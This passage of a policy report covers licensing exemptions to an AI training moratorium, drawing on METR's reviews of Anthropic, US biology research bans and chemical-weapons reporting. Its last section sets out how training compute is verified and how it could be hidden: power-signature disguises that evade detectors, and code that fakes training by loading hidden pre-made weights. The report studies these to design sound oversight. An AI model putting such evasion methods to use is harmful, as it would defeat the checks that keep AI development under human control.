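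Anthropic kept much more secret in a longer METR study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

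The redactions matter because a private document can give a different impression from a public one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence against Gyges's harshest conclusion, because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if its next invitation were in serious doubt.

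Halfway through the project, before METR had reached a view, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. A voluntary reviewer can do little about this except report it, because the company that invited the reviewer can also end the review. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the authority can refuse a training run for lack of access, which gives the applicant a reason to cooperate.

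METR sensibly handled one personal conflict of interest. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A government board should go further and remove a member from the case as soon as job talks begin. Otherwise the member may spend weeks deciding what to examine while hoping for an offer.

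The eleven-week study took about 1,100 hours (2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40), roughly nine times the 120 hours assumed for each application in the earlier staffing example. At that rate, ten reviewers would finish about 13 cases a year instead of 125. Most applications would be much simpler than a study of an entire company's research. But an authority that budgets 120 hours for a general-purpose model from a leading developer will probably read little beyond the developer's own report.

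More access will not settle every disagreement, because some risks still have no agreed measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of outside "auditing" when companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A board in this position has to use judgment, and readers can assess it only if they can see the evidence.

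### Publishing reasons and dissents

A board that publishes everything would give away trade secrets and possibly dangerous information, so it needs a test for what to withhold. METR has used one that a licensing board could adopt with few changes. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons were sound and fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether the redacted text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the company. The public version had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five were defensible, though it would have released part of one passage.

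Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions for that review. Some answers persuaded METR to drop or downgrade its objections, but another revealed methodological problems in one of the company's experiments, which made METR a little more suspicious of the rest. An AI board should record how a developer's answers change its findings, and why, so that a later reviewer can judge whether the answers were sound or merely persuasive. It should also check important answers itself. In an earlier pilot, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's replies were in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

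Written dissents are especially useful when a flaw is hard to see. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious problem. The chance that at least one of them notices it is about 83%, but the chance that a majority does is only about 16%.

- The chance that at least one reviewer notices is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.
- The chance that three or more notice is about 16%.

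If the board only counts first impressions, a member who has found a problem the others missed will usually be outvoted. In a good discussion that member would convince the others, but boards don't always have one, particularly near a deadline. Any member should therefore be able to demand a written answer to a specific concern before the board votes. The ozone panel works by consensus but must include minority views in its reports, and an AI board should have to include them too, at a minimum.

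The board also needs enough members to maintain a quorum when some recuse themselves. With fifteen members and a quorum of ten, six recusals for conflicts of interest would leave it unable to meet. This could easily happen when one of the largest AI companies applies. Appointing a few alternates in the same way and at the same time as the full members would be better than waiving the rules or finding substitutes in a hurry.

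### Should the board advise or decide?

All four treaty panels only advise, and governments sometimes reject their advice, as the ozone treaty's parties did over Canada's strawberry runners. The board in the Sanders–Casar bill would also only advise, though its advice is meant to be independent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

There are good reasons to leave the final decision with officials. Whether six fewer missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients are worth some added risk is partly a question of values, on which experts in training neural networks have no special authority. Voters can also remove the politicians who appoint officials. But a purely advisory board is easy to ignore, and a minister who badly wants a project can quote only the most encouraging sentence in a long report.

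A board could have the power to veto a training run if it found that the evidence did not meet the published safety conditions. Officials could not override the veto, but they could still refuse a run that met the conditions if they thought its benefits were too small. Governments would probably resist this for defence projects, and the board would sometimes block a run that would have been harmless, but that is a less serious mistake than letting a minister approve a dangerous one.

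### Lay members

Whoever sets up the board must also decide whether to include lay members, such as patients, judges, trade unionists or ordinary citizens with no background in AI. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed genetic engineering experiments in the United States, included people from outside science.

Lay members, such as retired judges, have fewer reasons to please the industry because AI companies are unlikely to offer them research jobs. They can also insist on an explanation in plain language, and a developer who cannot give one may not understand the risk very well. Where the science is as unsettled as Cotra describes, experts will often disagree about how much uncertainty is tolerable, and the people who would bear the consequences have a fair claim to be heard on that question.

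Lay members, however, cannot tell whether training code does what the applicant says it does. They will depend on summaries by staff or the more forceful experts, and may lend public legitimacy to decisions they had no means of questioning. A skilled applicant could also aim its presentation at them, telling moving stories about patients and saying very little about the training data. Each extra person with access to confidential files adds some risk of a leak.

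These objections are convincing for technical findings but much less so for the rest of the board's work. On a board of fifteen, four lay members could vote on whether the need for a run is great enough and what conditions to attach, and leave the other eleven to decide whether the safety evidence is sound. The lay members could also rule on recusals, because in a field this small the experts will often be judging friends and former colleagues and should not decide which of them may sit.

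## How US biology reviewed exceptions to its own bans

American biologists have worked under two research halts, and officials granted exceptions to both. The first began in 1974 and covered recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one species into another. Within seven years, most of this work needed no federal permission. The second began in 2014 and covered experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and the rules that followed it have become stricter. Both cases are closer to an AI training moratorium than strawberry farming or chip exports are, because officials had to judge research whose dangers nobody had measured.

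### From a voluntary halt to federal rules

Researchers at a 1973 conference worried that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The request had no legal force. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, to appoint expert advisers. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

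In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), they included 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind suitable barriers but that a few should not be done at all. The original halt had lasted about seven months.

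The advisory committee spent the rest of 1975 turning this agreement into detailed rules. At its last meeting of the year, it voted item by item on three rival drafts. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged when it announced them.

For permitted experiments, the guidelines matched precautions to the expected risk. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could barely survive outdoors. The guidelines also banned five kinds of experiment outright:

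- copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer-causing viruses;
- making recombinant DNA with genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- altering plant pathogens in ways likely to make them more virulent or spread to new hosts;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if this could spoil a medical treatment;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

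### Thirty months without a way to change the rules

The 1976 guidelines had no procedure for granting exceptions to these bans and none for amending the rules. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, later called this a failure by the agency. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory bacterium could start an epidemic. Researchers were particularly irritated that they also needed NIH's approval for every change to a project in progress.

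The revision took so long partly because NIH consulted widely. A workshop in June 1977 concluded that the bacterium, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published a first revision that September and held hearings in December. It then published a second version, 136 pages long, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. This brought in 170 responses and led to another hearing, as Talbot, an NIH official, recounted in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Fredrickson thought the extra procedure was worth the modest burden, because afterwards even the harshest critics could not complain that NIH had ignored the public.

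An AI authority could not safely allow a delay like that. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a factor of three a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixteenfold in thirty months (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6). A moratorium that left its FLOP limit unchanged for that long would become much weaker, whereas the unchanged biology rules mainly delayed harmless work.

### The power to grant exceptions

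The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and let the NIH director make exceptions to all five bans. The director first had to give public notice, allow time for comments and take the advisory committee's advice. The research also had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment". Unlike the ozone treaty, the guidelines did not require applicants to show that society needed the experiment or that no alternative existed.

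Some commenters on the revision wanted firmer standards for releasing organisms outdoors, and Fredrickson referred the question to the committee. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) that there were still no such standards more than six years later. By then NIH had approved three releases.

The committee that advised on exceptions started with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976 it added a professor of government and a bioethicist at its own suggestion. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Federal agencies sent non-voting representatives. The secretary of the department above NIH also took over appointing members from the NIH director, so the director no longer chose who advised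 on the director's own decisions.

Each university also had an institutional biosafety committee, which checked experiments locally. From 1978, each committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community. Many scientists had at first opposed local review, because they didn't want colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred to deal with NIH. Fredrickson thought this preference had made delays inevitable.

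In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA experiments at the two highest containment levels at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Lay people can evidently master a hard subject given enough time, but a board that needed 75 hours for every application could review very few.

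### From case-by-case review to general exemption

After 1978, anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the members discussed it in public and voted, and a senior official made the final decision. Until August 1982, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. The main changes for work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies, show how an exemption can grow:

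| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempts the classes of experiment with the lowest potential hazard and lowers containment for most others |
| January 1980 | Containment falls for many K-12 experiments, and many researchers need to notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment again and simplifies notification |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts K-12 work from the guidelines, along with work on a few other hosts |

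The 1981 exemption worked as a general authorisation that covered four-fifths of the field. An inspector could identify a laboratory's bacteria to check whether the laboratory qualified.

In April 1981, three months before the K-12 exemption, the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan by Susan Gottesman, as Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The committee was willing to release most of the field, but under her plan the rules stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and certain experiments still needed approval in advance.

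The evidence for relaxing the rules was good. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. NIH had also funded experiments to measure the risks. The agency had a reason to find them low, because it both promoted and regulated genetic engineering, a conflict of interest that a congressional research office pointed out in 1984. But a biased funder could not easily have hidden an outbreak, especially with so many laboratories working around the world.

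### The ice-minus experiment

The riskier exceptions still went through individual review, and one ended up in court. Some bacteria that live on plants help frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, had altered such bacteria so they no longer did. They hoped the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would displace the natural ones on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Spraying them on a field would break the ban on environmental release, so on 17 September 1982 the two scientists asked NIH for an exception.

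NIH announced the request five days later and received no comments. At the committee's meeting on 25 October, members raised doubts about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. They voted seven to five, with two abstentions, to recommend approval, but the director decided to wait. The applicants cut their plan from six sites to one. On 11 April 1983 the committee voted 19 to 0 in favor of the smaller experiment, and the director approved it on 1 June. The process had taken about eight and a half months.

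Up to this point the procedure had worked well. The director had treated a narrow majority as a warning, which led to a smaller experiment and a unanimous vote. The director had approved two earlier releases, of altered corn at Stanford and of tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell, but neither trial took place, so the Berkeley trial would have been the first approved release to go ahead.

In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group associated with the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other opponents sued, arguing that NIH had broken the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. On 18 May 1984, a week before the field trial was due to start, a judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release.

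The appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley trial in February 1985. It objected most strongly to how the committee had handled the risk that the bacteria would spread. The committee had given this risk one sentence in its minutes, acknowledging that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but stating that few would survive. A reviewer had copied that sentence almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. Nobody had considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The court lifted the wider ban on approvals, on the understanding that NIH would examine each release properly.

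The judges did not find that the experiment was dangerous. In a separate opinion, Judge George MacKinnon said the scientists' confidence was understandable because very similar bacteria already lived in the fields. He also blamed the campaigners for staying silent when NIH asked for comments. But a board that copies an applicant's safety argument can't show that it tested the argument, even if the argument is right. People reviewing AI exemptions will be tempted to copy from long technical files submitted by companies that know much more than they do. Reviewers should have to write their own account of the main danger and of what would happen if the applicant's safeguards failed.

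The EPA later took over regulating such releases. The Berkeley scientists treated a potato field in April 1987, more than four and a half years after their first request.

### What bound private companies

NIH's rules applied to institutions that received its funding. Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977 alone. Some would have extended controls to industry, but none of the 16 came to a vote in either house. NIH therefore invited companies to comply voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 had registered their biosafety committees with the agency. The guidelines required the director's approval for certain experiments with more than ten litres of culture, and several of these companies asked for it. NIH approved production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon this way.

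Companies had practical reasons to cooperate. Some states and cities had made the guidelines compulsory for everyone, and the appeals court expected judges to use them as a standard if a company's experiment harmed somebody. The arrangement was still lopsided. According to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, another ruling in June 1985 confirmed that NIH could review companies' proposals for outdoor releases but did not have to.

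Regulators could not rely on every company to comply voluntarily. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California firm, got a permit from the EPA to test ice-minus bacteria on strawberries. Campaigners challenged the permit and lost, in a case summarised in ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). That same month, the EPA suspended the permit and fined the company because it had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

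### The committee's decline

From the late 1980s the committee spent much of its time on human gene transfer, the insertion of new genes into patients. The FDA also had to approve gene-transfer trials, so researchers faced two federal reviews. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee. After objections, NIH (1996) instead proposed cutting its membership from 25 to 15. The committee lost its power to approve individual trials but continued to discuss new kinds of trial in public.

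The guidelines still formally allowed exceptions of the older type. Under NIH (1998), the most serious actions required 15 days of public notice, review by the committee and specific approval from NIH. In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the committee's remaining work on gene-transfer trials, and NIH (2019) made the change final in April 2019. A new committee that considers emerging technologies in general replaced the old one.

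NIH may soon replace the guidelines themselves. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones and require less paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would also apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Comments closed on 19 October.

### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

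In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn what a future pandemic might look like. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, and FDA staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the White House had asked two expert panels to review laboratory safety. That October, the White House also stopped new federal funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air.

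The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The criterion was need, whereas in 1978 it had been safety. An exception required no public notice and no vote by outside experts.

NIH stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS, which was causing outbreaks at the time. A pause with exemptions for almost half of its projects was probably either too broad or too easy to escape. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for each decision to know which.

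Whether the pause applied to a project at all was equally important but got even less scrutiny. An informal NIH committee advised on which proposals counted as gain-of-function research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how the committee handled plans to build hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH decided that these experiments fell outside the definition, but some of the hybrids later made mice with human genes sicker. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that opposes such research. NIH has said that the hybrids were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. The episode still shows that when a ban's boundary is vague, officials can in effect exempt a project by deciding that the ban doesn't cover it, without applying the exemption test.

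### Three reviews in four years

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a permanent review framework. A panel of officials would examine any proposal expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. The benefits had to justify the risks, no equally effective but safer method could be available, and the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely. The framework combined the questions about safety and need that the earlier tests had kept separate.

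The panel reviewed only three projects in the framework's first four years. The department did not publish the reviewers' names, and the public learned that it had approved two bird-flu projects only when journalists reported the approvals in 2019. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, the government's biosecurity advisers later found wide gaps in the system and found that privately funded research that might cause a pandemic went largely unseen.

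There may have been only three projects because few scientists proposed such work. But the panel saw only what the funding agency sent it, so it could do little about dangerous proposals the agency failed to refer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agency refers 40% of dangerous proposals and the panel stops 90% of those. Together they stop 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. A perfect panel would raise this to only 40%. If the agency instead referred 80% and the panel still stopped 90% of those, they would stop 72%.

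### Policy since May 2025

The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, and universities prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The University of Maine's summary of a June notice says NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

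The deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy, as Reason (2025) reported. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, so it took 441 days instead of 120. Forty projects had been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is an odd disease to dominate a list of pandemic risks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review, as Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

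The new policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition has seven parts, including making a pathogen more transmissible and helping it resist treatment, and it applies if the result could seriously harm society. The policy has no list of pathogens. Research that only might meet the definition can still get funding after an independent panel reviews it and makes a recommendation. The panel should answer within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security.

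The policy therefore has a procedure for deciding that research isn't dangerous, but no real procedure for exempting research that is. A project's fate depends heavily on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result, which rules it out, or only a possibility of one, which sends it to the panel. Officials are also asked in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which makes the boundary less clear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice.

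The four American tests ask for quite different things:

| Procedure | Who decides | What the applicant has to show | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 waiver | NIH director, with the committee's advice | No significant risk to health or the environment | Notice before the decision, and an open meeting |
| 2014 exception | Head of the funding agency | Urgent need for public health or national security | No notice required |
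| 2017 framework | Funding agency, after a departmental review | Benefits justify the risks, and no safer method would work as well | Very little |
| 2026 policy | Funding agency, after an independent panel's recommendation | The research does not meet the definition of dangerous | A yearly report on recommendations |

The medical consortium would probably pass an AI version of the 1978 test, because models of similar size are already public. It would fail the 2014 test, since no emergency depends on its model. It would have trouble meeting the 2017 criteria, as it would the ozone treaty's, because adapting an existing open model might work just as well.

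The 2026 policy is better in some ways. The panel must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Scientists must declare in writing whether their project might be dangerous, and they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if the declaration is false. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. A random audit at that rate would still miss three out of four false declarations, so it works mainly as a deterrent.

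Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the panel, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the date for implementation. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks. According to the policy, a complete ban would need an act of Congress. The policy also does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new pathogens, unless a foreign organisation or country of concern takes part. An AI authority therefore could not rely on biology regulators to catch a model built to design pathogens.

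### How far the comparison with AI holds

NIH could enforce its bans by withholding grants. Most leading AI developers raise their money privately, so a funding rule would bind public projects like the medical consortium but not the largest laboratories. The voluntary compliance of companies in the 1980s is weak evidence that AI companies would comply too. A drug company could make and sell insulin while following the guidelines, whereas an AI company's most valuable product may be the model that a moratorium forbids. Liability might persuade some companies to follow voluntary rules, but an authority that wants to stop them all needs legal penalties or control over the chips.

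Biologists also learned about the risks much faster than AI reviewers could. If *n* independent trials cause no harm, we can be about 95% confident that the chance of harm per trial is below 3/*n*.

- After a million harmless clones, the limit is 3 in a million.
- After 20 harmless frontier training runs, it is 3 in 20, or 15%.

Both results assume that the trials are alike and that any harm would be noticed. The assumption is reasonable for K-12, because a laboratory can keep using the same strain for decades. AI developers change their methods from one model to the next, so twenty safe runs would be even weaker evidence about the twenty-first than the formula suggests. A model's dangerous ability might also go unnoticed for months.

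The history of E. coli K-12 therefore mainly supports exempting narrow, stable classes of model, such as X-ray readers, because researchers could compare the results of many similar runs. There would be too few runs of general-purpose frontier models to justify exempting them, however well the first ones went.

Releasing an AI model's weights is more like releasing altered bacteria than working with them in a laboratory. NIH's environmental study warned that if an organism escaped, "subsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent". Stopping training would likewise not stop the spread of weights already on the internet. By 1981 NIH had exempted most laboratory work but still reviewed outdoor releases individually. An AI authority could also relax its rules on training while keeping those on publishing weights.

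The authority would also need a way to change its rules from the first day, which NIH lacked until 1979. Suspending an exemption should be easier than granting one. The authority could follow NIH's later practice of 30 days' notice, an open meeting and a published decision before exempting a new class of runs. After a worrying discovery, it should be able to suspend an exemption the same day and hold the hearing afterwards.

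## Declaration and reporting during an approved run

An authority can suspend a run on the day something goes wrong only if it hears about the problem that day. The medical consortium's training would take 22 days, so a single report at the end would come too late for the authority to suspend the run. Reports during the run also give inspectors figures to compare with the approved plan.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for permitted uses

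The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but countries may still make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. The treaty lists these chemicals in Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agent sarin and the shellfish poison saxitoxin. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the rules depend on the site:

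| Site | Limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The country's single small-scale facility | No reaction vessel above 100 litres, and 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres | Yes |
| One other site, for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other sites, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

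Each country approves its own sites but must notify the OPCW in advance. It must describe a new site at least 180 days before work begins there, give the same notice of planned changes, and sign an agreement on inspection procedures before the site opens. Both countries involved in a transfer give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. For each declared site, the country files a plan at least 90 days before the year begins and, within 90 days of the year's end, a report on what the site did. Inspectors visit the sites and monitor them with instruments. At the 10 kg sites, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical.

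According to OPCW (2025), 39 of the 41 countries that declared activities for 2025 under these rules or the treaty's rules for less dangerous chemicals sent at least part of the declaration by the deadline. The UK government says it filed its 2026 plan for Schedule 1 sites on 20 August 2025, six weeks before it was due. Punctual filing is weak evidence of accuracy, since a country with a secret programme would also file on time. The OPCW therefore needs inspections too, and it met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

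### Which of these rules suit computing

The graded duties carry over well to AI training. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g files nothing, just as a developer below 10^22 FLOP would file nothing under the MIRI draft agreement. Comparing a plan with the later result works for FLOP as well as for kilograms. An AI authority should also settle the terms of inspection before a run starts, to avoid disputes over access during it.

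Advance notice of model weight transfers would be useful, but a single waiting period may not suit every case. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use without the usual 30-day wait.

The same reporting schedule would be too slow for a training run. If the consortium trained its model in January, a yearly report could reach inspectors 14 months after the run finished. A 180-day notice period for changes would be eight times as long as the run.

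The one-tonne ceiling also suits AI training poorly, because two half-tonne stocks of sarin are about as dangerous as one tonne, but ten small models do not add up to a large one. A national FLOP budget could therefore supplement a limit on each run but not replace it. It might still force a government to choose between projects, since a budget of 10^25 FLOP a year would allow three runs of the consortium's size. Chemical inspectors can also detect a missing kilogram by weighing what is left, whereas copying model weights leaves the original in place.

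### A timetable for the consortium

A reporting schedule for the consortium's run might look like this:

| When | What the consortium does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | Gives the dates, site, number of chips and expected FLOP per day | Assigns inspectors and agrees terms of access |
| Two days before the start | Opens the site for a count of the chips | Checks serial numbers against the national register |
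| Every day | Sends an hourly log of FLOP, training tokens and chips in use | Compares the log with power readings |
| When the training procedure changes | Reports a pre-approved change the same day, and waits for consent to any other | Answers within a day |
| At 10^24 and 2×10^24 FLOP (about days 7 and 15), and at the end | Provides a saved version of the model | Tests it for dangerous abilities |
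| Within 24 hours of an incident | Reports thefts, break-ins, missing chips, gaps in the log or unexpected abilities | Decides whether to pause the run |
| Within 30 days of the end | Files a closing report with total FLOP, all changes, test results and abandoned attempts | Compares it with the licence |
| With the closing report, then every year | Lists every copy of the weights, where it is and who can use it | Makes spot checks |

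The first test comes at 10^24 FLOP because a developer with ordinary approval could train up to that point without an exemption. The list of weights has to include partly trained versions. If the consortium saves one a day, it will have 21 by the end of the run, and the last will be almost as capable as the finished model. The chemical treaty's yearly schedule does suit this list, because the weights will still exist long after the run.

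### Monitoring and model tests in the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement covers the early part of this timetable better than the later part. Countries must give the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) a register of their large chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the CTB must approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction. But the consortium's run could begin and end between register updates, so inspectors would still need to count its chips on site.

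Article VII lets the CTB monitor how operators use their chips. The CTB can use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, operators' declarations and re-runs of declared work. If these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. This gives operators a strong reason to make their sites easy to inspect.

The CTB approves small changes in advance. It can also ask for saved versions of a model, including the finished one, and pause training over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define that phrase and leaves monitoring details to an annex. Licences would be fairer to applicants if each one named the tests and scores that would trigger a pause.

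Under Article XIII, CTB officials can test finished models at the CTB's own facilities or in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues intend these tests to show whether the agreement's thresholds need revising, and the article sets no consequence for a model that does badly. The article applies to models trained "within the limits of Article IV". That clearly covers runs between the two thresholds, but it may not cover a run with permission to exceed the Strict Threshold, so the largest models could go untested. The CTB could prevent this by requiring tests in every carve-out and barring use of the model until it passes.

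No article requires a closing report, prompt notice of a theft or a list of who holds the weights. The procedure for disputes between governments is also too slow to deal with a problem during a run. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. In five days the consortium's chips would do 6.8×10^23 FLOP, more than a fifth of the whole run.

### How far inspectors can check declared compute

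Inspectors need to establish that the authority knows about every chip that could train a model, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls completeness, and that the known chips are doing what their operator declared, which it calls correctness. For an approved run at a known site, they mainly need to check correctness.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that operators could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many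 people know about any cheating and how well those people lie.

Experiments in 2026 suggest that power readings can help catch training on chips that should not be training at all. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training, in which chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. On simulated data, their method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings a second. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

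In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to a real chip's power supply, recorded the permitted work (idling and running an existing model), and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

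Both methods would be useful for the other chips in the consortium's data centre, but much less useful for the 4,000 that are allowed to train. Kimpson's method relies on reference recordings that contain no training. When Kimpson added training to them, the software could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. For an approved run, the reference recordings would have to include training. Inspectors would then need to tell one training run from another, which is probably much harder.

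They could instead repeat part of the training themselves. Two full runs that start from different random numbers produce different but equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, so comparing their final weights would prove nothing. But a short stretch that starts from the same saved version of the model and uses the same data in the same order should give almost exactly the same result.

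Suppose the consortium falsified the records for 24 of the run's 526 hours. Re-running 20 hours chosen at random would have about a 61% chance of exposing at least one false hour. Re-running 60 would raise the chance to about 95% but take 11% as much compute as the original run. Re-runs can also fail to detect some kinds of cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could submit code that appears to train a model but really copies in weights prepared earlier and hidden in the data.

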